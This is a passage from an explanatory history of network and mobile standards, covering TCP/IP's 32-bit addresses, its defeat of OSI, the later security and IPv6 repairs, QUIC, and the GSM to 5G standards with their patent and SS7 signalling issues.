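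The designers reopened the question of address length in about 1977, when they separated IP from TCP. Cerf (2019), in *When did "32" bits for IP register as "not enough"?*, describes three camps, which favoured 32 bits, 128 bits and an address of variable length. Programmers disliked variable length because the software would have to work out where the next field began in every packet. Longer addresses also used up scarce capacity. A packet carrying one typed character was 41 bytes long, including 40 bytes of TCP and IP headers. With 128-bit addresses for the sender and recipient, it would have been 65 bytes long and taken 10.4 milliseconds to send on the 50-kilobit lines of the time, instead of 6.6.

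Cerf, who was by then managing the programme at ARPA, chose 32-bit addresses after a year of argument. He did not want another round of writing and testing software for a new packet format when harder problems were waiting. *Vint Cerf on the Origins of 32-bit IP Addressing* transcribes his remarks at a 2008 panel, where he said that 32 bits was "enough for an experiment" and that he had expected to design a production version if the experiment worked. Cerf (2009), in *IPv4 address size debate*, adds, "We sort of neglected that step."

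Local networks, which could link the computers in a single building, began to appear in the late 1970s and made it obvious that there would be far more than 256 networks. The designers responded by dividing the same 32 bits differently, into a few very large networks, more medium-sized ones and many small ones. This wasted addresses, because an organisation with 300 computers was too big for a small block of 256 addresses and could receive a medium one of 65,536. In the 1990s a more flexible system of block sizes reduced the waste, but addresses were still 32 bits long. Ross Callon, another engineer in the 2019 discussion, recalled a 1980 proposal for what was essentially IP with 64-bit addresses. The proposal became the starting point for a rival protocol instead of a revision of IP.

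Noel Chiappa, whose question prompted Cerf's 2009 reply, asked about a simpler precaution, which was to include a header field for the address's length and allow only the value "4 bytes" at first. This would have kept packets easy to process while leaving room for longer addresses, but it might not have worked, because programmers could have ignored a field that never varied.

### The changeover of 1 January 1983

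The Defense Department adopted TCP/IP as a standard in 1980, and in 1982 the ARPANET's managers decided that every computer on the network must switch from NCP to TCP/IP. NCP and TCP/IP packets used different channel numbers, so the managers could program the network to reject only NCP. They did so for one day in mid-1982, which caused an uproar among sites that had not converted, and for two days that autumn. On 1 January 1983 they turned NCP off permanently. Several years of planning had gone into the change, and Leiner and colleagues report that it went surprisingly smoothly.

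NCP had been in use for more than ten years, and no site could gain by abandoning it on its own. The switch to TCP/IP worked because one organisation controlled the network and could cut off anyone who refused, and because there were few computers to convert. Cerf puts the number at a couple of hundred, and InternetNews' *30 Years of TCP/IP Dominance Began with a Deadline* puts it at about 400. By January 1993 the internet had more than 1.3 million computers, and nobody could have turned off its protocol.

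In hindsight, the changeover was also the best opportunity to lengthen the address. Every site had to install new networking software anyway, and some people had doubted for at least two years that 32 bits were enough. But the packet format had been stable since 1978, and a new one would have delayed the deadline, which was already hard to enforce.

### How TCP/IP gained its installed base

DARPA paid BBN to write TCP/IP software for the Unix operating system, and paid the University of California, Berkeley to build the protocols into its version of Unix. Much of the computer science research community used Berkeley's version every day. Manufacturers such as Sun Microsystems then based commercial workstations on it, so their customers received TCP/IP with the machine.

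In 1985 the US National Science Foundation (NSF) started NSFNET, a network for all of higher education. Dennis Jennings, who led the programme, worked with researchers on the decision to make TCP/IP mandatory. A university that accepted NSF money for a connection also had to open it to all qualified users on campus, so the protocol spread well beyond computer science departments. NSF spent $200 million on the programme between 1986 and 1995. By the time the ARPANET closed in 1990, TCP/IP had displaced or marginalised most other long-distance network protocols.

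Participants still disagree about which of these mattered more. In the same 2019 discussion, Craig Partridge called the NSF decision critical, while Clem Cole thought TCP/IP would have succeeded anyway because of cheap workstations running Berkeley Unix. *The Business of Internetworking* (2022) also credits start-ups such as 3Com and Cisco, which sold networking equipment to large organisations. These explanations are compatible. Unix gave people the software, NSF gave them a large network to join, and the start-ups sold the equipment for joining it. Each made the others' contribution more valuable, as typists, typewriters and typing schools had done for QWERTY.

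### The contest with OSI

In the 1980s most governments expected the Open Systems Interconnection (OSI) protocols, rather than TCP/IP, to become the standard. In 1975 an international group chaired by Cerf had proposed a packet protocol to the CCITT, the International Telecommunication Union committee that set telephone and telegraph standards. *The Internet That Wasn't* (Russell, 2013) recounts that the CCITT, which telephone engineers dominated, rejected the proposal as risky and untested. Cerf resigned and joined ARPA, where a small community of contractors could settle the design among themselves. Other members of the group turned to ISO, which set up a committee on OSI in 1977.

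OSI's supporters wanted computers from different makers to communicate, so that customers would not depend on IBM or the telephone monopolies. The committee's chairman, the American database expert Charles Bachman, divided networking into seven layers, from cables at the bottom to programs such as email at the top. Separate committees wrote standards for each layer, and each standard had to go through three drafts before the final text. Delegates from ten countries came to the first full meeting in 1978, and many had a company's products to protect. The computer engineers wanted packets to travel independently, as they do under IP, while the telephone engineers wanted a fixed path for each connection. They could not agree, so they put both designs into OSI.

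Such compromises made the standards very hard to implement. The layer that corresponds to TCP came in five versions. Maathuis and Smit, in *The Battle Between Standards*, quote a trade journalist's 1987 estimate that fully testing that layer alone would take 100 million scenarios. Some manufacturers left out features to save money, and their products then failed to work with those of other companies. ISO also charged for copies of its standards, while the TCP/IP documents were free to read.

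OSI nonetheless had strong official support. ISO published the overall OSI model in 1984, and the European Community, many national governments, IBM and Digital Equipment backed OSI. In 1985, the year NSF required TCP/IP on its network, a US National Research Council report recommended that the Defense Department move from TCP/IP to OSI, and the department accepted. In 1988 the Commerce Department required federal agencies to buy OSI-compliant computers after August 1990.

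By then, customers were losing patience. In 1989 Brian Carpenter, an OSI advocate, received a standing ovation at a European conference for a talk called "Is OSI Too Late?" *From TCP/IP to MCP* (Bucknall, Byrley and Hammond, 2026) reports that by the early 1990s many ISO committees were coordinating their work on OSI by email over TCP/IP. The World Wide Web, which also ran on TCP/IP, drew in millions of new users from 1993, and European governments dropped their OSI-only policies in 1994. Parts of OSI survived, including the format of the digital certificates that websites use to prove their identity.

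TCP/IP was thus a de facto standard that defeated a formal one. By 1986 its upkeep had passed to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), one of several task forces under a board of ARPANET veterans. Within two years anyone interested could take part. The IETF has no members and no seats for governments, and it decides by "rough consensus", which working group chairs judge without a formal vote. Proposals had to come with working software, whereas OSI's committees aimed to complete a specification before anyone built it. Participants in the IETF still have unequal influence. Large companies pay employees to take part, and the most influential tenth of contributors wrote between 32 and 42 percent of its drafts in the 2010s.

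### Did TCP/IP win on quality?

Maathuis and Smit used a method from Liebowitz and Margolis to test this history for third-degree path dependence, the survival of an avoidably inferior product. They judged quality by what experts wrote at the time, chiefly in the trade magazine *Data Communications*, and market share by the number of networks or countries using each standard.

The reviewers rated OSI's file transfer protocol above the internet's and considered TCP/IP's security weak, but they also found OSI slow, complicated, expensive and often unavailable. Use of TCP/IP was growing quickly by the early 1990s, while the number of countries using OSI rose from 25 to 31 between April 1992 and January 1993 and then stagnated. Maathuis and Smit concluded that TCP/IP was the better choice at the time, and that any path dependence could only have been first-degree, the harmless kind.

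They acknowledged one weakness in their method. Reviewers may have praised TCP/IP partly because it was already available and widely used, which reflects a network effect rather than quality. They quoted a 1994 report by NIST, the US standards agency, which said the situation might have been quite different if OSI products had reached the market at competitive prices before TCP/IP became entrenched.

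The argument that users were never locked in is less convincing. One example offered for it is the ARPANET's move from NCP to TCP/IP, which happened only because the managers forced it. The other is SURFNET, the Dutch university network, which added TCP/IP alongside its older protocol in 1992. SURFNET was joining the larger and faster-growing network, as one would expect if network effects were strong.

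Maathuis and Smit also ruled out second-degree path dependence, a reasonable choice that people later regret. They expected a new version of IP to solve the shortage of addresses. More than twenty years later, the new version had reached only about half of users. TCP/IP may well have been better than OSI, but the 32-bit address should be compared with the longer addresses that Cerf's colleagues proposed in 1977, and by that comparison it is a good example of second-degree path dependence.

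### The two elephants

Engineers often sum up OSI's failure with a rule about timing. A new subject attracts a burst of research and, some time later, a wave of commercial investment, and standards should be written between the two. A standard written too early rests on a poor understanding of the subject, and one written too late will be ignored because companies have already invested in their own designs. Andrew Tanenbaum's textbook *Computer Networks* calls this "the apocalypse of the two elephants", because the two waves look like elephants on a graph, and credits it to David Clark of MIT, the internet's chief protocol architect in the 1980s.

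Clark's page at MIT, MIT CSAIL's *David Clark*, lists the phrase under "Oddities" with the comment "I never said that". It also confirms that he did say "We reject kings, presidents and voting", in a 1992 talk to the IETF. The slides for that talk, Clark (1992), in *A Cloudy Crystal Ball*, suggest where the other phrase may have started. The talk's alternative title was "Apocalypse Now", and the slides call OSI "the standards elephant of yesterday" and describe the difficulty of "assigning the correct degree of fear to distant elephants". Bradner (2006), in *Internet architecture*, confirms that the distant elephants were problems such as security and addressing. The slides do not discuss research, investment or the gap between them. Somebody may have combined the talk's title and its elephants with an existing rule about timing, but this is a guess.

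The rule fits the internet's history only partly. OSI was late, because TCP/IP already had users, but it was also early, because its committees wrote standards for products that nobody had built. Cerf chose the 32-bit address during the research stage and meant to revise it afterwards, but commercial investment began before anyone had done so, and there was no obvious gap in which to reconsider it.

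### Why security was missing

The early internet connected a small number of universities and contractors whose staff largely trusted one another, and public access seemed implausible. Some researchers also thought strong security undesirable. Bucknall and colleagues quote an argument that a community of scholars should not have to build high walls, because they would impede the flow of information and skilled colleagues could climb them anyway. The designers did give security some thought, since Cerf recalls that military concerns brought specialists into the project in the mid-1970s. Even so, IP could not check that a packet came from its stated source address, and neither TCP nor IP encrypted the contents.

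In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a self-copying program that disabled over 6,000 computers, about a tenth of the internet at the time. Around the same time the security researcher Steve Bellovin showed how an attacker could impersonate a trusted computer by forging its address. Clark devoted much of his 1992 talk to security and summed up the current plan on one slide as "Leave security at end point. Pray."

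### Four repairs

Engineers have since written protocols that correct most of these faults. The table gives the year each became a published standard and how widely people used it in 2026.

| Repair | What it adds | Year | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPv6 | 128-bit addresses | 1998 | About half of Google's users |
| HTTPS | Encryption between browser and website | 2000 | Over nine in ten pages that Chrome users load |
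| DNSSEC | Signatures on the internet's directory of names | 2005 | Under 10 percent |
| Route validation (RPKI) | Signed records of who may announce an address | 2012 | About half of routes |

HTTPS has been by far the most successful repair, but it took about two decades to become widespread. The web's protocol, HTTP, sends everything unencrypted, so anyone along the route can read or alter a page. The browser company Netscape developed an encryption layer in the mid-1990s, which the IETF adopted in 1999 under the name Transport Layer Security (TLS). HTTPS is HTTP carried over TLS, and it worked well apart from the deliberately weak export-grade ciphers that US law imposed on early versions. Sites that took card payments used it because the payment industry required them to. Most others did not, because they had to buy a certificate and install it, which was difficult, and their owners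 saw little direct benefit. In 2017 half of the most popular websites still used plain HTTP by default.

Bucknall and colleagues, who studied these repairs for lessons about the protocols that AI agents use, attribute the spread of HTTPS to three events. A non-profit service called Let's Encrypt began issuing free certificates automatically, browsers started warning users when a site was not secure, and the US government required all federal websites to support HTTPS by the end of 2016. Because the events overlapped, nobody can say how much each contributed, but Let's Encrypt removed most of the cost, and the warnings gave site owners a reason to act by making sites without HTTPS look dangerous to visitors. Unlike the other repairs, HTTPS protected a site's visitors as soon as the site adopted it, whatever other sites did, because browsers already supported it.

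DNSSEC offers no such immediate benefit. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as example.org into an IP address. Its answers originally carried no proof of origin, so a forged answer could send a user to an impostor's machine. DNSSEC lets the owner of a name sign the answer. The signature is useful only if the user's network checks it, and checking is worthwhile only if many owners sign, so each side has reason to wait for the other. A signing mistake can also make the name unreachable for anyone whose network checks signatures. HTTPS has further weakened the case for DNSSEC, because an impostor usually lacks a valid certificate for the site.

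Route validation checks the announcements that networks make to one another about which addresses they can reach. Networks originally accepted these announcements on trust. In February 2008 Pakistan's state telephone company, trying to block YouTube within the country, announced YouTube's addresses to the rest of the world and cut off much of its traffic for about two hours. With route validation, the holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed record of which network may announce it, and other networks can reject announcements that do not match. The protection also depends on other networks checking the records, but a relatively small number of large carriers handle most long-distance traffic. Once several of them began rejecting bad announcements, a signed record protected its owner across much of the internet. The check covers only the network at the end of the route, so an attacker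 can still forge the path in between.

### IPv6 and address sharing

By 1991 the shortage of addresses was a recognised problem. *Future of Internet Architecture* (Clark, Chapin et al., 1991) described increasing strain from the internet's growth and discussed whether OSI would replace TCP/IP. In 1992 several leaders of the internet's standards bodies recommended that the community consider OSI's equivalent of IP, which already had longer addresses. According to Russell, hundreds of engineers protested at the July meeting where Clark spoke, and then removed those leaders. The IETF instead designed its own successor to IP, called IPv6. Its addresses are 128 bits long, the length that Cerf had thought excessive in 1977, which allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ of them.

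IPv6 is not backward compatible with the existing version, IPv4. IPv4 packets have no room for a 128-bit address, so a computer that supports only IPv4 cannot reply to one that has only an IPv6 address. Any protocol with longer addresses would have had this problem. Network owners who adopt IPv6 must keep running IPv4 alongside it, or pay for equipment that translates between the two, until nearly everyone else has switched. Early adopters bore the cost of two systems and could reach no more websites than before.

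Progress has consequently been slow, and its extent depends on the measure. Ford (2026) reports that the share of users reaching Google over IPv6 first passed half on 28 March 2026, at 50.10 percent. Tom's Hardware's *IPv6 usage reaches historic 50 percent across Google services* (2026) reports that APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region, puts worldwide use at 43 percent. Bush (2026), in *More than half of google traffic is now ipv6*, points out that IPv6 made up only about 10 percent of traffic at a large exchange in Seattle where networks interconnect. Google's figure counts people, many of whom use phones and home connections that their providers have converted to IPv6. APNIC's *Google hits 50% IPv6* (2026) cautions that uptake is more complex and varied than a single worldwide line shows.

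IPv6 also competed with network address translation, which was easier to adopt. Engineers described this method in 1994. It lets many devices share one public address. A home router gives each device a private address that is valid only inside the house. When a laptop sends a packet to the internet, the router replaces the private address with its own public one, changes the port number (a 16-bit number in the TCP or UDP header that identifies a connection) and records the change in a table. When the reply reaches that port, the router looks up the entry and forwards the packet to the laptop. With 65,536 port numbers, one address can serve a whole household or office. After the central pool of unassigned IPv4 addresses ran out in February 2011, internet providers increasingly used the same method to share one address among many customers.

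A network that adopted address translation solved its own shortage immediately, while one that adopted IPv6 could not give up IPv4 until others had moved too. Each new translator also reduced the demand for addresses, and with it the pressure on everyone to move to IPv6. Companies that needed more IPv4 addresses could also buy them from owners who had spare ones.

A device behind a translator cannot easily receive a connection it did not request, because the router has no table entry for it. Home servers, internet calls and direct file sharing therefore need workarounds. Clark had warned of a similar change in 1992. He expected poor security to lead organisations to put relays between themselves and the internet, and said relays "signal the end of flexible service introduction".

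### How QUIC got past the equipment in the middle

Middleboxes are translators, firewalls and similar devices between the two ends of a connection. Many read the TCP header as well as the IP header and discard anything unfamiliar. IP was meant to carry any protocol, but a translator that recognises only TCP and UDP port numbers will usually drop everything else. This is partly why SCTP, an alternative to TCP that the IETF published in 2000, remains rare on the public internet.

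Even new versions of established protocols can fail. While engineers were testing TLS 1.3, the latest version of the encryption used in HTTPS, some middleboxes broke connections that announced an unfamiliar version number. The final specification, published in 2018, therefore puts the previous version's number in the old field and the real one elsewhere. The address-length field that Chiappa described might not have helped for the same reason, since equipment makers who had only ever seen the value 4 could have built devices that assumed it.

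Google began developing QUIC, a replacement for TCP, in 2012. QUIC combines TCP's reliable delivery with encryption, which lets a browser connect with fewer exchanges of messages, and one lost packet no longer holds up unrelated parts of a page. Its designers placed it inside UDP packets, which most middleboxes already let through. They also encrypted nearly all of QUIC's own header, including the packet numbers. Middleboxes cannot depend on fields they cannot read, so engineers can change those fields later without middleboxes disrupting connections.

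An incident in October 2016 showed the value of encrypting packet headers. Google changed a single bit in a still-readable part of the QUIC header, and one brand of middlebox started dropping QUIC packets because its maker had used that bit to recognise them. The version the IETF standardised in May 2021 leaves very little of the header readable, and a separate document lists the few features that must stay the same in every future version.

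QUIC also avoided the waiting problem that slowed IPv6 and DNSSEC. Google owned a popular browser, Chrome, and many of the most visited websites, so it could introduce the protocol at both ends by itself. If a network blocked QUIC, Chrome used TCP instead and the user noticed little. In June 2022 the IETF published HTTP/3, a version of the web's protocol that runs over QUIC, and by 2025 about a third of websites supported it.

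Network operators objected to the encryption because they had used TCP's readable headers to find faults and measure delays. After a long argument, the IETF gave them one readable bit that flips once per round trip, so operators can time the connection, but made its use optional.

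## Mobile phone standards from GSM to 5G, 1982–2026

Mobile phone companies replaced their main radio standard about once every ten years, while the internet kept its 32-bit addresses. The first generation of mobile networks (1G) began around 1980 and the fifth (5G) in 2019. In all of these networks, an operator divides the country into small areas called cells, puts a base station with a radio transmitter and receiver in each one, and passes a call from cell to cell as the caller moves. A phone works only on networks whose radio standard it supports.

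### Who chose GSM

First-generation networks sent speech as an analogue signal, which varied continuously with the sound of the voice. The Nordic countries shared a system called NMT, but Britain, West Germany, France and Italy each used a different one, so a car phone bought in one country usually did not work in another. Gruber and Verboven (2001), in *The evolution of markets under entry and standards regulation*, attribute this variety to state telephone monopolies, which treated mobile service as a sideline and used it to develop the skills of national equipment makers.

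In 1982 the Nordic and Dutch operators proposed a common system to CEPT, the association of Europe's postal and telephone administrations. CEPT set up a working group, the Groupe Spécial Mobile (GSM), under the Swedish engineer Thomas Haug. Ericsson's *End of Franco-British cooperation* quotes Haug's fear that Europe would otherwise be stuck with incompatible systems for the rest of the century.

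The GSM group consisted of operators from 13 countries. Philippe Dupuis, who led the French delegation, recalls in *Operators' cooperation in early GSM standardisation* (2007) that most were government-owned monopolies that also acted as regulators and protected a national manufacturer. Manufacturers joined the formal work only after 1987, although they had influence through their governments. In 1983 French and German manufacturers proposed an analogue standard to keep out the Nordic and British ones. Their opposition to any foreign system left both countries with few mobile customers and the frequencies around 900 megahertz (MHz) almost unused. GSM therefore had little installed base to displace in two of Europe's largest markets.

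The main dispute was over the radio design. After field tests in Paris in the winter of 1986–87, the group had two candidates. Most delegations had contributed to a narrowband design using time-division multiple access (TDMA), in which several phones share a channel by taking turns in short time slots. The French manufacturer Alcatel offered a ready-made wideband design that performed well but was largely proprietary. At a meeting in Madeira in February 1987, every delegation except the French and the West German favoured the narrowband design. The two governments gave way over the next three months, and on 19 May ministers from France, West Germany, Italy and Britain signed a settlement in Bonn.

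France secured one technical condition, frequency hopping, which makes a phone and its base station change channel many times a second. A caller in a spot where one channel is weak then loses only a fraction of each second's signal, and hopping spreads interference among all callers. Most delegations had feared the complexity, so the group made hopping optional for operators but compulsory in every phone. An operator could therefore start using it years later without replacing its customers' phones. Dupuis thinks GSM would soon have lost to a rival technique without hopping, though he had argued for it.

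### The operators' promise and the law

A specification did not guarantee that anyone would build a network. On 7 September 1987, at Britain's suggestion, 15 operators from the 13 countries signed an agreement in Copenhagen. According to Ericsson's *All agreed*, they promised to use the common standard for their next networks and to open those networks in 1991. Manufacturers could now invest with some confidence of having customers. Hillebrand (2007), in *Milestones of the GSM/UMTS Development*, records ten contracts for GSM network equipment in the autumn of 1988. The detailed specifications took three years and filled about 6,000 pages.

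The Council of the European Communities supported the agreement with two measures. The *Council Recommendation of 25 June 1987* set a timetable for service to begin by 1991, reach major cities by 1993 and cover the main routes between them by 1995. The recommendation was not binding, but the accompanying *Council Directive of 25 June 1987* was. It required every member state to reserve part of the 900 MHz band by January 1991 for a digital service that met a common specification and let customers use their phones in other member states. The directive did not mention GSM, but no other system met these requirements.

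Dupuis remembers the European Commission as little help, because its experts doubted that the group would agree or that digital technology would work. *Our history*, by the GSMA, the trade association that grew out of the 1987 agreement, gives the Commission more credit because the Commission proposed reserving the frequencies. Both accounts come from participants. The reservation prevented any operator from filling the band with a rival system.

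The first GSM call took place in Finland in 1991. In 1992 Finnish and British operators signed the first agreement for roaming, which lets customers use their phones on another company's network. GSM had a million users by about the end of 1993, 100 million in 1998 and a billion in 2004.

### The American choice

In the early 1980s the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) approved a single analogue standard, AMPS, so Americans could use one phone across the country. The FCC did not choose a digital successor. In 1989 the industry itself agreed on a TDMA system that could carry three times as many calls as AMPS. *Can Cellular Phone Companies Agree On a New Standard for Transmission?* (Bradsher, 1990) reported that a small San Diego company, Qualcomm, was urging operators to wait for a different technique with up to 20 times the capacity.

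Qualcomm's technique was code-division multiple access (CDMA), which military radios had used for decades. All phones transmit at once over the same wide band of frequencies. Each multiplies its signal by its own code, which the base station uses to pick that signal out from the others. Neighbouring cells can use the same frequencies, unlike under AMPS or TDMA. But a phone close to the base station could drown out those further away, so every phone had to adjust its power constantly, over 50 or more levels instead of the seven on existing phones. One academic engineer told Bradsher that the capacity claims were about 50 percent too optimistic.

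Some of the largest operators postponed the decision and planned for both systems. They could wait because every new digital phone would also work on AMPS. The dispute became so bitter that, according to RCR Wireless News' *25 YEARS*, people in the industry called it the "holy wars". When the FCC released new frequencies for digital phones in 1994, it again let the companies that won licences choose their own technology. Four digital systems came into use, including GSM.

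### Which approach served users better

Europe moved faster than the United States at first. Gandal, Salant and Waverman (2003), in *Standards in wireless telephone networks*, note that every country in Europe had at least one GSM operator by March 1995, when the FCC completed its first auction of the new frequencies. Part of that gap arose because the FCC was slow to release frequencies, not because it let operators choose a standard.

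Gruber and Verboven used data from 140 countries between 1981 and 1997 to try to separate the effect of rival standards from that of competition between operators, which is possible under a single standard. Rival analogue systems in one country slowed the yearly growth in users by about 6 to 7 percent on their measure. The estimates for digital systems pointed the same way but were too uncertain to rely on, because only eight countries had more than one. Competition between operators had a large and much clearer effect. Koski and Kretschmer (2005), in *Entry, standards and competition*, also found that a single standard sped up the launch and spread of digital service, but that operators sharing a standard competed less aggressively on price.

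The other differences between the European and American markets faded. Cabral and Kretschmer report that prices were roughly comparable and that roaming was clearly better in Europe early on, but that by the mid-2000s roaming was almost seamless in both markets and similar shares of people had phones. By 2003 three of the American systems had nearly equal nationwide coverage. The American market never settled on one system because the networks were interconnected, so a customer on any system could call a customer on any other. This weakened the network effect that had decided the contests over typewriters and video recorders. Incompatibility mattered mainly to travellers, whose phones might not work on the local network, and to manufacturers, who lost economies of scale.

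The best argument for the American approach is that it gave CDMA a chance. GSM's designers had fixed their choice in 1987, two years before Qualcomm showed CDMA to the American operator PacTel. CDMA had problems at first, but American networks proved that it worked at scale. According to a later account in RCR Wireless News, it was a shock when the operator Ameritech tore out its TDMA network to install CDMA. Both main third-generation standards used CDMA, including the one Europe chose. In terms of Cabral and Kretschmer's model, Europe acted like a policymaker concerned with today's users, and the United States like one concerned with future users. Cabral and Kretschmer conclude that either Europe or the United States made a mistake, or the two had different aims. They also conclude that a policymaker who gives some weight to both groups of users may do best to favour no standard.

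*Evolving Technologies and Standards Regulation* (Cabral and Salant, 2009) offers a reason why separate standards might lead to more research. In its model, two firms each try to improve a technology. If they share a standard, an improvement by either benefits both, so a firm gains nothing from its own success if its rival also succeeds. If they keep separate standards, a firm that succeeds alone can demand more than half of the gains when the two later merge their standards, and a firm whose rival succeeds still benefits from succeeding too. Both therefore spend more on research. The result holds only if the immediate gains from sharing a standard and the extra profit from being temporarily ahead are both small.

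The history of CDMA supports the market approach less clearly than this suggests. South Korea's government made CDMA its only national digital standard, and the country's network, which opened in 1996, was among the first to show that CDMA worked with large numbers of customers. A government mandate therefore helped to prove the technique that Europe's mandate had excluded. Europe could benefit from CDMA in the next generation without running the large-scale trial itself only because other countries had chosen differently.

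An early technical lead did not decide the third generation either. Ericsson, Nokia and Siemens backed WCDMA, which was incompatible with Qualcomm's CDMA2000. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), which had taken over GSM in 1989, weighted its members' votes by their sales in Europe and required 71 percent for approval, so Qualcomm had little say. The EU formally allowed other systems after American pressure, but national regulators assigned frequencies in a way that made CDMA2000 hard to use, and no operator adopted it in the bands set aside for 3G.

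In January 2003 CDMA2000 had almost 32 million users and WCDMA had 160,000. Gandal and colleagues warned that Europe's commitment to WCDMA could prove very costly. By the end of 2006 WCDMA had almost 100 million connections in more than 50 countries, according to GSMA. CDMA2000's early lead mattered less than the existing customer base of GSM operators, who already served most of the world's customers and chose WCDMA for their next networks.

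### Patents on a shared standard

A patent is essential to a standard if no product can meet the standard without using the invention. GSM's designers tried to avoid letting any single patent holder block it, but *Intellectual property rights, strategic technology agreements and market structure* (Bekkers, Duysters and Verspagen, 2000) found that the finished standard had many essential patents. Motorola held many of them and preferred to exchange patents with a few established manufacturers rather than sell licences. Newcomers with no patents to exchange found the market hard to enter.

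ETSI responded in 1994 with a patent policy that is still the model for the industry. It asks the holder of an essential patent for an irrevocable written promise to license it on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" (FRAND) terms. If the holder refuses, ETSI looks for another technique and may stop work on that part of the standard. ETSI seeks the promise while engineers are writing the standard and can still design around the patent. Without it, once manufacturers had sold millions of phones, the holder could charge for the cost of switching as well as for the value of the invention.

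The policy does not define a fair price, so courts have had to decide what counts as fair. In 2015 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the holder of an essential patent who has made a FRAND promise must warn an alleged infringer and make a specific written offer, including how it calculated the royalty, before asking a court to ban the product. The alleged infringer must then reply promptly and in good faith, with a counter-offer if it rejects the first. In 2020 the UK Supreme Court decided that a British court could set the terms of a worldwide licence. It also held that "non-discriminatory" does not entitle every licensee to the lowest rate the holder has ever given.

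Qualcomm shows how much such patents can be worth. For a 5G phone that also supports older generations, its published rate is 3.25 percent of the first $400 of the price, or at most $13 a phone. Qualcomm (2026) reported that its licensing division took in $1.59 billion in the last quarter of 2025 and kept 77 percent of that as profit before tax. The chip division took in $10.6 billion and kept 31 percent. Licensing brought in about an eighth of the company's revenue but more than a quarter of the two divisions' combined profit. US competition authorities sued in 2017 over Qualcomm's refusal to sell chips to phone makers that had not taken a patent licence, and lost on appeal in 2020.

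Companies therefore have a strong reason to get their own techniques into each new standard. The income also pays for research and for the engineers they send to the next round of meetings.

### A new generation every ten years

In December 1998, standards bodies from Europe, the United States, Japan and South Korea formed the 3rd Generation Partnership Project (3GPP) to develop WCDMA. Chinese and Indian bodies joined later. 3GPP later wrote the fourth- and fifth-generation standards. The International Telecommunication Union sets the performance that each generation must reach, and 3GPP's members, mostly companies, work out how to reach it. They publish a new set of specifications, called a release, about every two years. Each release has to work with equipment built for earlier releases of the same generation, but a new generation can start with a new radio design.

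| Generation | First commercial network | Main radio standards |
|---|---|---|
| 1G | 1979 | Seven analogue systems |
| 2G | 1991 | Four main digital systems, including GSM and CDMA |
| 3G | 2000 | WCDMA and CDMA2000 |
| 4G | 2009 | LTE |
| 5G | 2019 | 5G NR |

The schedule of new generations let the industry end the split between GSM and CDMA. Verizon, the largest American CDMA operator, announced in 2007 that it would adopt LTE, 3GPP's fourth-generation standard, and a year later Qualcomm abandoned its planned successor to CDMA2000. LTE shares the airwaves mainly by splitting each signal across many narrow frequencies, which suits fast data better than TDMA or CDMA. CDMA, the technique at the centre of the "holy wars", thus dominated only the third generation.

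Moving to a new generation of mobile network is expensive because operators have to run the old and new networks side by side, as internet providers do with IPv4 and IPv6. Mobile operators have switched much faster than internet providers because they benefit without waiting for others to switch. A customer with a 4G phone gets faster data immediately and can still call people with older phones, because equipment between the networks converts the calls. New generations also come with new frequencies, and most people replace their phones every few years anyway.

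3GPP began studying 6G in 2025, and the International Telecommunication Union aims to approve it in 2030, so companies that lose an argument over one generation's standard know roughly when they can raise it again.

### Choosing the codes for 5G

The choice of error-correcting codes for 5G in 2016 shows who makes these decisions now. Radio signals pick up errors, so the transmitter adds extra bits that let the receiver detect and correct them. A crude method is to send every bit three times and take the majority, which triples the length of the message. Better codes need far fewer extra bits. For data, 3G and 4G used turbo codes, which French researchers had introduced in 1993.

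Two alternatives had strong support. Robert Gallager developed low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes at MIT around 1960, but they were too demanding for the computers of the time. A receiver can check many parts of an LDPC message at once, which suits very fast connections. Erdal Arıkan of Bilkent University in Turkey published polar codes in 2009, and they are particularly good for short messages. Qualcomm and Samsung were among the companies that favoured LDPC, while the Chinese manufacturer Huawei had invested heavily in polar codes.

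3GPP's radio working group chose 5G's error-correcting codes at two meetings in 2016. In Lisbon in October, it chose LDPC for long blocks of data. In Reno, Nevada, in November, it chose LDPC for short blocks as well, and polar codes for the control messages that tell a phone when and how to transmit. The group decides by consensus and avoids formal votes, but companies sign one another's proposals, so everyone can see how much support each proposal has. All three candidates, LDPC, polar and turbo codes, would have worked. The split had a technical basis, because control messages are short, but it was also a compromise between companies that had invested in different codes. Every 5G phone now needs decoders for both LDPC and polar codes.

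State-owned operators and four ministers settled the equivalent dispute in 1987, whereas the participants in 2016 were company engineers, although national feeling still played a part. In 2018 Chinese internet users accused the computer maker Lenovo of betraying Huawei by supporting LDPC in Lisbon, and Lenovo's founder publicly defended the company's patriotism.

### The signalling system that trusts everyone

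New generations mostly replace the radio link. The messages that operators send one another to set up calls, deliver texts and find roaming customers have changed much less. The 1987 recommendation specified Signalling System No. 7 (SS7), which the telephone industry had developed in the 1970s, for mobile networks. Its users were then a small number of telephone companies, mostly state-owned, that knew one another. SS7 cannot check that a message comes from the network it names, or that the sender has a legitimate reason for sending it.

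Thousands of companies now have access to SS7, and some rent that access to others. Anyone with access can look up the location of a customer's phone, or falsely register the customer as roaming so that their texts go elsewhere. German researchers demonstrated such attacks publicly in 2014. In 2017 thieves in Germany used SS7 to intercept the texts that banks send to confirm payments, and emptied customers' accounts.

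The signalling protocol for 4G kept much of SS7's reliance on trust between operators. 5G added a gateway at the edge of each network that encrypts messages and checks their sender, but it protects a roaming customer only when both operators use 5G core networks, and most roaming still relies on older ones. An operator that stopped accepting SS7 messages would cut its customers off from networks that still use it, so operators have instead installed filters that block suspicious messages. In 2025 the British regulator Ofcom banned mobile operators from leasing out the network addresses that give access to SS7.

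### Switching off the old networks

Old mobile networks keep running long after their successors arrive. European law reserved the 900 MHz frequencies for GSM until 2009, when the EU amended the directive to admit 3G and any other system that could coexist with GSM. Operators want to close old networks because the same frequencies carry far more data under 4G or 5G and because each network needs its own maintenance. Phones that still accept 2G are also exposed to its weak encryption.

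The order in which operators close their old networks varies by region. AT&T shut its 2G network at the start of 2017, and the three largest American operators had all closed 3G by the end of 2022. Japan ended 2G in 2012, and NTT Docomo scheduled the closure of the country's last 3G network for March 2026. Most European operators have closed 3G first and kept 2G, which uses little spectrum and still serves as a fallback for voice calls. Germany's operators ended 3G in 2021, and Deutsche Telekom plans to end 2G in 2028. In France, Orange scheduled the closure of 2G for 2026 and 3G for 2028. British operators have agreed to close both by 2033. In India and much of Africa, millions of people still use basic 2G phones.

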